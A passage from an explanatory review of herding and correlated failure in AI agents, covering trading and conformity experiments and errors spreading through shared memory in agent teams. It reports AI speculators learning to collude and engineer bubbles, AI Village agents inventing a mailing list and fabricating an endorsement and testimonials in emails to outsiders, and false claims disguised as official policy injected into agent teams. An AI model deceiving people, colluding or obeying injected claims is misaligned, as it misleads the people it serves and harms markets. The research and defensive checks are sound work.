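Cipriani and Guarino's design isolates copying, which is almost never possible with trading records. But agents can also fail together without copying, and one of Hansen and Lee's variations happens to show this. They made red signals mean good news and green signals bad, the reverse of the usual convention in Western markets. The instructions stated the new meanings clearly, but Claude 3.5 still got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.7 was hardly affected, and Nova Pro mostly handled the change.

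The eight Claude 3.5 agents in each of those markets made the same mistake because of their common design, and they did not need to see one another to make it. Hansen and Lee's average error rate across the four models, about 25 percent, describes none of the markets well, because one model always made this error and the others seldom or never did.

The experiment also gives each trader a separate signal, but real traders often read the same news. Suppose eight traders in the responsive-price market all use one AI service to interpret a company's results, and the service is right 70 percent of the time. In the remaining 30 percent of cases, all eight trade in the wrong direction. If the asset is worthless, their buying drives its price to 99.9. With eight independent signals of the same quality, all eight traders would be wrong about once in 15,000 cases, and the price would finish on the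 wrong side of 50 about 6 percent of the time.

In both markets every trader follows its own signal, so both would score as fully rational on Hansen and Lee's measure. The original paper suggested that AI could make traders' reactions more varied. The 2026 draft adds that if traders also use AI to interpret information, their signals may become more alike and markets more correlated.

Participants in the experiment also cannot borrow. Each trades one unit, once, and a formula guarantees that every trade has a counterparty. With buyers always available and no automatic risk rules, the selling loops of 1987 or 2010 could not have occurred however the agents behaved. We therefore can't use a finding that models rarely herd in this market to predict whether a fund run by the same models would have to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral.

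An agent that trades only once also has no reason to influence what others do next. In a real market, an agent can buy because it expects others to follow and plans to sell to them later.

### Agents that profit from other agents' imitation

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes joint work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on this kind of trader. Their model includes a few well-informed speculators and positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. It also includes arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispricing but have limited means to do so.

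How much such speculators could earn depends on the previous section's loop gain. In a simple example, a share costs $100, its price moves by $1 for every million shares bought or sold, and the loop gain is 0.5. The speculators buy 4 million shares, which raises the price to $104, so they pay $102 on average. Feedback investors buy in response to this rise, and then to the further rises their own buying causes, until they have bought 4 million shares and the price is $108. The speculators then sell everything before the feedback investors react. The price falls to $104, so the speculators receive $106 on average and make $4 a share, or $16 million. When the feedback investors sell, the price returns to $100. They bought at an average of $106 and sold at an average of $102, so they lose the same $16 million.

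Without feedback investors, the speculators would have bought and sold at the same average price and gained nothing. If the speculators' own purchases raise the price by x, their profit per share in this simplified case is

profit = xκ / (1 − κ)

If x is $4, the profit is $1 a share at a loop gain of 0.2, $4 at 0.5 and $16 at 0.8. Strong feedback therefore makes markets unstable and rewards anyone who can set it off. Speculators can also profit from a fall in the same way, by selling first and buying back after others have followed.

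De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators may amplify the effect of positive-feedback traders instead of correcting it. Some institutions may have done much the same in 1987 by selling ahead of the portfolio insurers, as the Brady report suggested. A copy-trading leader with enough followers could try this alone.

A group of speculators has a harder task, because each has a reason to sell before the others. Suppose two speculators each hold 2 million shares when the price reaches $108. If they sell together, each gets an average of $106 a share. If one sells first, it averages $107 and the other averages $105. Dou calls this a problem of time inconsistency, because once the bubble is large, it no longer pays to stick to the joint plan. Punishing a defector is also difficult, because its early sale may prevent a large bubble from forming.

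In the simulations, AI speculators overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned by trial and error, using algorithms with an explicit planning component that estimates how a trade today will change the situation tomorrow. They settled on rules that depended on whether the price had crossed certain levels, which let each respond to the others. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to create bubbles and exploit them. Goldstein (2026) describes the result as aggressive buying in tandem, followed by a coordinated exit and a crash-like reversal.

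An earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), found that simpler learning algorithms, with no planning component, could also come to collude without any agreement. Those speculators kept their profits above the competitive level, which made prices less informative and markets less liquid. The planning speculators go further by deliberately moving the price away from the asset's value, because they have learned how other investors will respond.

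*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the amplification of feedback traders mathematically, without relying on that particular algorithm, for learning agents that trade against an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a fixed formula. The paper also argues that to detect such feedback, a regulator needs a statistic that takes account of the order of price changes, such as a comparison of price swings over long and short periods. The variance over ten days is ten times the variance over one day if daily changes are independent, and larger if rises tend to lead to further rises.

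The speculators in these models act on their own information and on a forecast of what others will do, so they are not herding. The imitators are the feedback investors on the other side of the trade, who react to signs of earlier purchases. This complicates Hansen and Lee's hope that more rational traders would mean fewer bubbles. That may well be true in a market with no feedback investors, but where there are many, a trader that reasons further ahead can make more money by starting a bubble than by correcting one.

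So far the evidence for this comes from theory and simulation. Dou and his colleagues assumed that feedback investors exist and gave the speculators a stable environment to practise in. In a real market, followers who lost $16 million might change their rules, and new speculators might arrive. Deliberately moving prices can also be illegal. But real markets do have positive-feedback investors. Portfolio insurance, stop-loss orders and forced liquidations all lead to sales after prices fall, and a program that can predict these sales could profit by selling first.

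## Language-model agents that see one another's choices

Hansen and Lee's language-model traders herded only when their prompts recommended it. In other experiments, which don't involve trading, language models follow one another readily, and often more than people do. Each agent sees a count or list of other agents' choices and then makes its own.

### Songs in parallel worlds

Hashemi and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, which served as a test for copying in the first section. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked.

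For each of the 13 models, 1,440 agents chose alone in the independent world, and 720 took turns choosing in each of the 16 influence worlds, where they could see the recommendation counts. Half of the influence worlds listed the titles in random order, which Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence, and the other half put the most recommended titles at the top, which they call strong influence.

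The design comes from Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some participants also saw how often others had downloaded each song, which made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Hashemi and colleagues used the original Music Lab data as their human benchmark.

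Their first measure, divergence, is how far the recommendations in an influence world moved from those in the independent world. If p is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world and p₀ its share in the independent one, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

p × ln(p / p₀)

In a hypothetical world with only two songs, each song gets half the recommendations when agents choose alone. When agents can see the counts, song A gets 90 percent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. It would be zero if the shares had not changed.

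The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and songs. If song A gets 90 percent in one world and song B gets 90 percent in the other, the divergence is 0.37 in both, and the unpredictability is 0.8 because each song's share differs by 80 percentage points. The winner in this case depends on which agents happen to choose early. If song A gets 90 percent in both worlds, the divergence is still 0.37 but the unpredictability is zero, because the counts lead to the same winner each time.

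The models' mean divergence was about nine times the human benchmark under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The models herded more when the lists were ranked, with divergence about 65 percent higher, so the human figure must have more than tripled for the ratio to fall that far. Part of that increase probably came from people's preference for the top of any list, which they showed even when the order was random. Most models hardly showed this preference.

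These averages cover very different models. For each population, the next table compares two predictors of a song's popularity under strong influence. One is its popularity when agents chose alone. The other is its share among the first 30 agents in the same world, which Hashemi and colleagues used to predict its share among all later agents.

| Population | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation with first 30 agents |
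|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In worlds populated by agents running Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the first 30 agents' choices almost determined how the other 690 ranked the songs. That ranking bore little relation to what the same model recommended when it could not see other agents' choices. Early choices by GPT-5 agents also predicted later ones well, but the model's own song preferences explain much of this, because the early choices already reflected them.

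More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation fell just short of statistical significance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also diverged less than the others. The effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate because there were only 13 models and the reasoning models were mostly at the top of the index. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did.

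People's cascades also tended to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world's choices with the independent ranking. In Music Lab, the second half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The lack of consistent correction matters most for models like Gemma 3 4B, which strayed far from the ranking and so had more to correct. Every world stopped after 720 agents, so correction might still have come later.

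The comparison with people is inexact. Music Lab's participants heard the songs and could sample as many as they wanted, while the models read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. In the weak-influence condition, people saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. People also downloaded songs for themselves, whereas the agents decided what to recommend to others, a task for which popularity is arguably relevant. Such details can affect the results. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the models' mean divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. The models' ranking barely changed, so the differences among them are better established than the ninefold gap with people.

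### When the options have no merits of their own

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. One agent at a time saw what every other agent currently favoured and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

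Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority, and nearly all fitted the same formula. Let m be one option's lead as a fraction of the group, so that a split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. The chance that the next agent picks that option is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows others. At β = 0 it picks at random. With a 60 to 40 split, it joins the majority with a probability of 55 percent if β is 0.5, 60 percent if β is 1 and 77 percent if β is 3. In the first case the lead shrinks, because agents join the majority less often than its current share. In the last case it grows. For a small lead, then, β works like the loop gain for a small fall in price, with the same threshold of 1.

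Complete agreement requires a stronger pull toward the majority, meaning a higher β. Even when nearly every agent has picked the same option, each still picks the other one with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. When β is 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and will often reach full agreement by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 20, and they almost never all switch to the majority option at the same time.

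For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement becomes practically unattainable at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still reach full agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

These limits offer little protection against correlated failure. In the example with 20 dissenters, the group does not reach consensus, but 980 of its 1,000 agents still make the same choice. A large group stops herding only when β falls below 1.

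The more capable models in this study followed the majority more, the opposite of what Hashemi and colleagues found. One possible reason is that a capable model can find a basis for its own judgement in song lyrics but not in the letter k. Another is that herding rises with capability up to a point and then falls. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, was one of the stronger models in the earlier study and in the lower half of the later one. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

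De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used options that models do have views about. They gave groups of 50 agents 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from social justice to environmental policy, and tested nine models. The same formula worked once they added a term h for the model's own preference:

P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

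If β is 3 and h is 0.3, an agent picks its preferred opinion 86 percent of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 1.5 percent of the time when all the others hold the opposite opinion. A group that starts out evenly divided will settle on the opinion its members prefer, but one that starts with the opposite opinion will keep it for a very long time. With β at 3, agents would have to pick their preferred opinion more than 93 percent of the time at an even split to keep the group from getting stuck this way.

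Traps of this kind were common. The calculation showed that groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with 60 percent for the version of Gemini in the study and 30 percent for the version of ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues checked the calculation by starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the side they did not prefer. It correctly predicted on which pairs the groups would stay there and on which they would recover. Groups of Gemma 3 27B returned to renewable energy from every starting point when the alternative was fossil fuels.

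Temporary pressure can also leave a group stuck with a view it did not prefer. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 agents that never changed their answer moved 50 ordinary agents away from their preferred view, and the 50 did not return to it after the 35 left. De Marzo and colleagues warn about "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 is not a small number relative to 50. On a question about energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's view only while they were present.

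### Why a large group can be more predictable than a small one

Agents can come to agree without seeing the whole group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters.

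Running thousands of language-model agents this way would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues first recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated groups of any size by drawing choices from these probabilities, and checked that the results closely matched direct runs of the models.

GPT-4o had no preference between the words "White" and "African" before its first encounter. Yet groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of ten 72 percent, groups of 100 98 percent and groups of 1,000 every time. Luck in the first few encounters decides the result in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, leaving a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories. That bias doesn't show up when a single agent with an empty memory makes one choice.

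Interaction can even reverse a preference. Single agents based on Llama 3.1 preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depends on the model. All four models started out almost equally neutral between "her" and "his", but groups based on two of the models converged on "her" and groups based on the other two converged on "his".

This growing certainty makes correlated failure more likely. If a company runs ten separate groups of three agents, they will probably not all settle on the same word, but ten groups of 1,000 will. If that choice is a mistake, all ten groups make it, although no group can see another. Agents copy one another only within their own group, but because every group uses the same model, the copying leads them all to the same choice.

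Although each song world had 720 agents, the worlds' outcomes differed widely, probably because recommendation counts are permanent. An early lead stays visible to everyone, whereas Flint's agents remember only their last five encounters. This explanation is a guess, because the two designs differ in many other ways. Flint and colleagues also point out that, unlike the agents choosing between letters, their agents see only their own partners' choices, which may be why most of their large groups still agreed. The exceptions were large Llama groups, which often failed to settle on either word in two of the pairs.

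### How sure the agent is, and how it hears from others

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied single decisions, mostly with GPT-4o mini. An agent answered a multiple-choice question, saw another agent's answer and then answered again. They took the probability the model gave each option as its confidence in that option.

Agents switched answers most often when they had been unsure of their own answer and the other agent's answer had also seemed plausible. They switched 48 percent of the time if the other agent gave their second choice, and 29 percent of the time if it gave the option they had thought least likely. The difficulty of the questions had an even larger effect. When the other agent gave their second choice, agents switched on 58 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions but on only 9 percent of an easier science test.

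How the answers were presented also changed the results. When agents saw how many others supported each answer, as a number or a percentage, they mostly kept their own answer if it had majority support and switched more often if it did not. When they saw each agent's answer separately, the number of supporters had less effect. Adding reasons made them switch more on factual questions, and so did putting the opposing answers first. Telling an agent to "be stubborn" had no effect on factual questions.

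Cho and colleagues then had groups of five agents revise their answers to hard questions after seeing one another's. One version combined everything that had made agents switch answers more often, including showing them the other agents' reasons and claiming that those agents had graduate degrees. Another version used the options that had made agents switch less often.

| | Most persuasive version | Least persuasive version |
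|---|---|---|
| Agents that switched | 63% | 36% |
| All five agreed on the right answer | 29% | 16% |
| All five agreed on a wrong answer | 25% | 53% |

The last row follows from the paper's figures for agreement and accuracy. Surprisingly, the agents that switched more were also less likely to end in a unanimous mistake. But only the persuasive version included reasons, so those agents received new arguments as well as other agents' choices. The result therefore doesn't show that following others by itself improves accuracy. It does mean that how often agents change their minds is a poor measure of the harm from herding.

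### Predicting a network from one agent

If an agent's reaction to others can be measured, the behavior of a whole network should be predictable. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried this for social media posts in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all based on the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent sees only the post and how many of the accounts it follows have shared it. If it declines to share, it decides again each time that number rises.

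They first tested a single agent. For each number of contacts k that occurred in their networks, and each possible number m of those contacts who had shared the post, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share the post too. This gave the probability f(m, k) that an agent with k contacts shares the post at a single decision when m of them have shared it.

The next step accounts for repeated chances. By the time m contacts have shared, the agent has decided once at each number up to m, unless it shared earlier. The chance that it has shared by then is one minus the chance that it declined every time:

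F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If the probabilities at one, two and three sharing contacts are 10, 20 and 40 percent, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 57 percent.

The last step calculates how far the post spreads through the network. The fraction of agents that share the post at the start gives the chance that any one contact has shared it. From that chance, one can calculate how many of an agent's k contacts have probably shared. F then gives the chance that the agent shares too, which raises the chance that a contact has shared. Repeating the calculation until the numbers stop changing gives the final size of the cascade.

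Whether a few sharers can start a large cascade depends on how many new sharers each one brings in, a quantity much like the loop gain. In a network where every agent has three contacts, each new sharer exposes two others to the post. Agents with three contacts shared a post supporting gun rights 82 percent of the time after one contact had shared it, so each new sharer would bring in 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 more on average, and the post would spread. The figure was at most 23 percent for the study's three other posts, two on migration and one on defunding the police. Each new sharer of those posts would bring in fewer than one other on average, so the posts would spread widely only if enough agents shared them at the start for many to see several sharers at once. In simulations on a sparse network, the gun-rights cascade jumped to about 73 percent of agents once about 1.6 percent shared the post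 at the start, while the other three cascades grew gradually with the number of initial sharers.

The forecasts closely matched simulations in which the language model made every decision, although two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini say this agreement is expected because their agents had no memory and saw only information that the measurements included.

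An agent with ten contacts, two of whom had shared a post, almost never shared it. An agent with 100 contacts, 20 of whom had shared, did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, even though the fraction was the same. When Baumann and Starnini replaced the measurements with one average curve based on the fraction alone, the forecast failed badly in networks with a few highly connected agents. It predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would be enough for a large cascade, when in fact 4 to 13 percent of agents had to share first.

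A test of one agent can predict how a group will behave, but only if the agent sees in the test what it will see in use. Even here, that took about two million queries per post. The results come from one small model with one prompt, which told agents to maximise engagement. Testing agents that remember past exchanges or read one another's arguments would require many more measurements.

### Why did the model traders behave differently?

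Hansen and Lee's experiment differs from the song experiment in at least five ways that could explain why their traders didn't herd.

| | Model traders | Song recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% | Titles and lyrics, with no right answer |
| Cost of joining the majority | A less favourable price, except in one version | None |
| Payoff | Trading profit | None |
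| Models | Four, from 2024 and early 2025 | Thirteen, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Agents per run | 8 | 720 |

Prices are the easiest explanation to rule out, because the models kept following their own signals even when Hansen and Lee fixed the price.

The age of the models doesn't explain the difference either. Among the song recommenders, the more capable models herded less, so the older models that acted as traders should have herded more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B were also used in both Hansen and Lee's experiment and the one with meaningless letters. With the letters, Claude followed the majority strongly enough to reach agreement in groups of 1,000, and Llama did so in small groups, but neither herded as a trader without advice. This suggests that the task matters more than the model, although the comparison is between separate studies, not within a controlled test,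 and the versions of Claude may have differed.

Researchers have only partly tested how payoffs affect herding. Changing the value of the experimental currency, or telling the traders to maximise profit, made little difference to Hansen and Lee's results. The agents choosing between letters followed the majority without any reward, so herding doesn't require one. Flint's agents earned points for matching, but the experiment had no version without points for comparison. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test whether a reward for accurate predictions would make song recommenders more independent.

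The length of the run could affect the final result but is less likely to explain individual decisions. In the simple cascade model, copying starts as soon as one option is ahead by two, and the traders often faced leads of that size. In a longer run, a weak tendency to copy has more time to build up, and the counts grow larger, which may make them more persuasive than a few trades. None of these experiments gave model traders a history of several hundred trades, so this explanation is untested.

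The remaining factor is the strength of an agent's private evidence, which can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues found that agents switch more when they are unsure, and De Marzo and colleagues found that a strong enough preference protects a group from getting stuck. But the traders stuck to their private signals even though these were fairly weak, being wrong 30 percent of the time. Strong evidence doesn't always protect an agent either. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up in which models compared the lengths of lines in an image. The models were right every time when alone, but began giving wrong answers when the prompt indicated that a group had chosen the wrong line.

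The traders' signal may have stood out because its stated accuracy was easier to use than a list of other agents' trades. The song recommenders, by contrast, had lyrics that were hard to score and totals that were easy to compare. Cho's results show that presentation can change how often a model switches, but none of these studies tested whether it explains the difference between the traders and the recommenders. A direct test would give song recommenders a numerical rating of known accuracy for each song, or replace the traders' signal with a news article.

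If this explanation is right, a trading agent that reads company news and sees a ranking of the shares other funds have bought may behave more like the song recommenders than like Hansen and Lee's traders.

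## Errors passed on through shared messages, memory and documents

A popularity count, like those in Hashemi and colleagues' tests, at least makes it clear that the information comes from other agents' choices. This is often unclear when agents work as a team. They read one another's notes, drafts and summaries, and a sentence in a shared document looks the same whether its author checked the evidence or guessed.

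### How one mistake comes to look confirmed

Suppose four agents are planning how a company can leave a software contract by 31 December. The contract requires 90 days' notice, so the company must give notice by 2 October. One agent misreads the contract and writes "notice period: 30 days" in the team's shared notes. A scheduling agent retrieves the note, treats it as fact and calculates a deadline of 1 December. A writing agent puts this date in a draft for the client without mentioning its source. A checking agent searches the shared folder, finds that the notes, the schedule and the draft agree, and marks the date as confirmed.

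Three documents support the date, but only one agent ever opened the contract. The team could have caught the error at any step:

| Step | What goes wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the record | The note gives the wrong notice period | Require the exact wording of the clause beside any fact taken from it |
| Retrieving | The scheduler treats the note as established | Label the note "unverified" and open the contract before setting a deadline |
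| Restating | The draft drops the source | Attach the source to the claim automatically, so that it travels with it |
| Confirming | The checker counts three documents | Trace each document to its origin and count the origins |

Adding another reviewer would not help if that reviewer also read only what the team had written. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting*, an essay on teams of agents, Kozobarich describes a real case from the study *Agents of Chaos*. Two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them and treated their agreement as a second check, but both had relied on the same sign of the sender's identity, which an attacker could have faked.

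### Documented cases

Something like the contract example has happened several times in the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research group AI Digest. Agents from several companies each get a computer, internet access and a memory file, and they share a group chat while working on goals that take days or weeks.

In 2025, four AI agents were organising an event in San Francisco when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file named after it. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the time lost at more than eight hours.

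During the same project, the agents came to believe that their sign-up form had received responses that were later lost. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces an organiser's message telling them this was false. The organiser thought one agent had hallucinated the claim and the others had then recorded it in their memories.

Correcting a shared error doesn't always work. Kozobarich describes an incident in which agents spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this for gaslighting. Their logs showed a long search and much discussion of the document, but this activity resulted from the mistake and was not evidence that the document existed.

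In another case, an error reached people outside the experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and several Claude agents emailed charities about it. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also said that Heifer had "validated" the tool and called this "social proof". Opus 4.1 wrote the validation claim in its memory file next to its own record of the rejection. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Opus 4.1 was telling outsiders that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

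The way the agents store memories makes it easier for errors to be passed on. Kozobarich explains that after 40 actions an agent must decide what to add to its memory file, and summarises the file when it gets too long. A conclusion usually survives several rounds of this, but the reasoning behind it and any doubts about it may be lost. If they are, the agent starts its next session from a summary that gives no reason to distrust the conclusion.

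Copying doesn't fully explain the Heifer emails. When the Claude agents later promoted a puzzle game, most began to invent users and testimonials after five to ten emails, even though no agent had started them off with a false claim. This suggests that the models shared a tendency to embellish because of their common design. In the Heifer emails, Sonnet 4.5's message probably determined which false claim they embellished. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the same Village and wrote seven truthful emails.

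In one case from software development, an error spread through files instead of conversation. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced it to October 2025, when somebody added 47 sets of model-written instructions for coding agents to a public repository. At least two sets included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages. By January 2026, the instruction appeared in 237 repositories, including one with a Japanese translation, and every copy traced back to the same source.

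Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could. After an initial burst of downloads by automated scanners, the package was still downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen takes these downloads to be agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts don't show who is downloading. People probably did much of the copying between repositories. No harm resulted, but a programmer who searched for the name and found it in 237 repositories would have had good reason to think it belonged to a real package.

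Agents need a way to correct errors as well as notice them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a way of cheating spread among 100 agents through a shared library within 27 minutes. Agents that objected had no way to dispute or remove the entries.

These cases show that, outside controlled tests, errors can spread through reused agent output, but they don't establish how often this happens. Tekofsky describes the events in the Village as existence proofs rather than measurements, and found that agents from late 2025 were more truthful than earlier ones.

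### A model of how the error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They followed one false claim through a team of agents and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. They defined a false consensus as one in which the share of agents that had adopted the claim stayed above a set threshold for a set number of rounds, which excludes errors that the team quickly corrected.

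In their model, sᵢ is the probability that agent i currently relies on the claim. Each message from an agent that relies on it has a chance β of persuading a reader, and an agent that relies on it drops it in the next round with probability δ. If agent i reads messages from agents j and k, its probability in the next round is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − (1 − βsⱼ)(1 − βsₖ)]

The first term covers an agent that already relied on the claim and kept it, and the second covers one that newly adopts it. If β is 0.4, a reader that receives the claim from one agent has a 40 percent chance of adopting it. Receiving it from two agents raises the chance to 64 percent, and from three to 78 percent. In the model, every message is a separate chance to persuade the reader, even if the senders copied one another, so the model describes agents that count copies as evidence.

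While few agents have adopted the claim, it should spread if

βρ(A) > δ

where A is a table of who reads whom and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the network multiplies a message as it circulates. With five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if everyone reads everyone, 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a central agent, and 0 if messages pass down a line and never return.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. The values of ρ(A) in the next table follow from how they arranged the agents.

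| Who reads whom | β | δ | βρ(A) | Agents reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| All messages go through a central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way line | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The condition wrongly predicts that the claim will not spread along the one-way line, where βρ(A) is zero. The claim reached 92 percent of the agents. An error can do damage in a line without multiplying, because it only has to be passed on once at each step, as in the contract example. Xie and colleagues call their condition a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk, and it could be falsely reassuring for one-way workflows.

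The full model matched the codeword's spread in these three arrangements to within about 3 or 4 percentage points on average, but it had two adjustable numbers and only four points on each curve to match. Repeating a codeword also differs from believing a false claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of actual false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

### What happened in working systems

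Xie and colleagues then tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents in each. They gave the first agent in each workflow an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, an average of 89 percent did. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these did not reliably stop the error.

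These figures are better evidence of how errors spread than of how readily agents accept them. The notice was part of the agent's system instructions, which models learn to follow, so the agent was already committed to the error when the experiment began.

How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error that began with the manager infected the whole team. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7 percent in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. Workers in these systems don't read one another's messages, so a worker's mistake spreads only if the manager accepts it and passes it on. This arrangement protects a team against its workers' errors but makes it depend on the manager.

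They also report that errors become harder to reverse with time. When a correction came at step 2, the team had gone through an average of 1.0 rounds with the error, compared with 3.9 when it came at step 6. But this measure counts the erroneous material produced before the correction, so it would rise with any delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

In further tests, the false claim arrived in an ordinary message instead of the system instructions. A plain false claim rarely reached the final result, although in one combination of framework and task it did in 47 percent of runs. When the message presented the claim as official policy or an urgent security matter, it reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks, and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth. The agents could therefore discard a false claim, but often failed to when it appeared to come from an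 authority.

### Checking claims between agents

To limit the spread of errors, Xie and colleagues put a checking program between the agents. It splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender for rewriting.

Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts cause most of the difficulty, and the program has three settings for them. The light setting labels them as unverified and forwards them. The balanced setting checks them against outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as one that summarises the others' work. The strict setting checks all of them.

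The next table covers three frameworks. It also gives the average for disguised claims alone, because the overall averages include plain false claims, which often failed.

| Protection | Usable result without the false claim | Same, disguised claims only | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Light | 88% | 84% | 21,227 | 150 |
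| Balanced | 91% | 89% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 93% | 91% | 57,610 | 218 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of cost.)

The light setting gives most of the benefit. The strict one uses 2.7 times as many tokens to raise the share of good results by five percentage points. The program also reduced how far the false claim spread within teams. In one framework, 80 percent of agents relied on the claim at the end without protection, compared with 18 percent with the light setting and 4 percent with the strict one.

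Splitting messages into claims helps because a guard can block one false claim and let the rest of the message through. A competing guard that judged whole messages kept the false claim out of 79 percent of final results, but only 11 percent of runs ended with a result that was both usable and free of it. Detecting false claims without blocking them did little good. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but stopped them from blocking claims, 3.1 percent of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2 percent with no protection. That version also used nearly five times as many tokens as an unprotected team.

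These results depend on having a reliable reference to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base, but many teams work on questions that have no such reference. If the program wrongly confirms a claim, it will then use that claim to check others. The attackers in the tests also did not adapt to the program.

### Counting origins instead of statements

Source tracking lets a program discount repeated claims without checking whether they are true. Each claim carries a record of its origin, and any agent that restates the claim passes on the record, so the program can count five restatements of one observation as one.

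If each report is 70 percent reliable, as in the opening example, five independent reports of default would justify 98.6 percent confidence in a default. If four of them restate the fifth, the right figure is still 70 percent. In the contract example, the checker would have found that the notes, the schedule and the draft all came from a single reading of the contract, and could have read the contract again.

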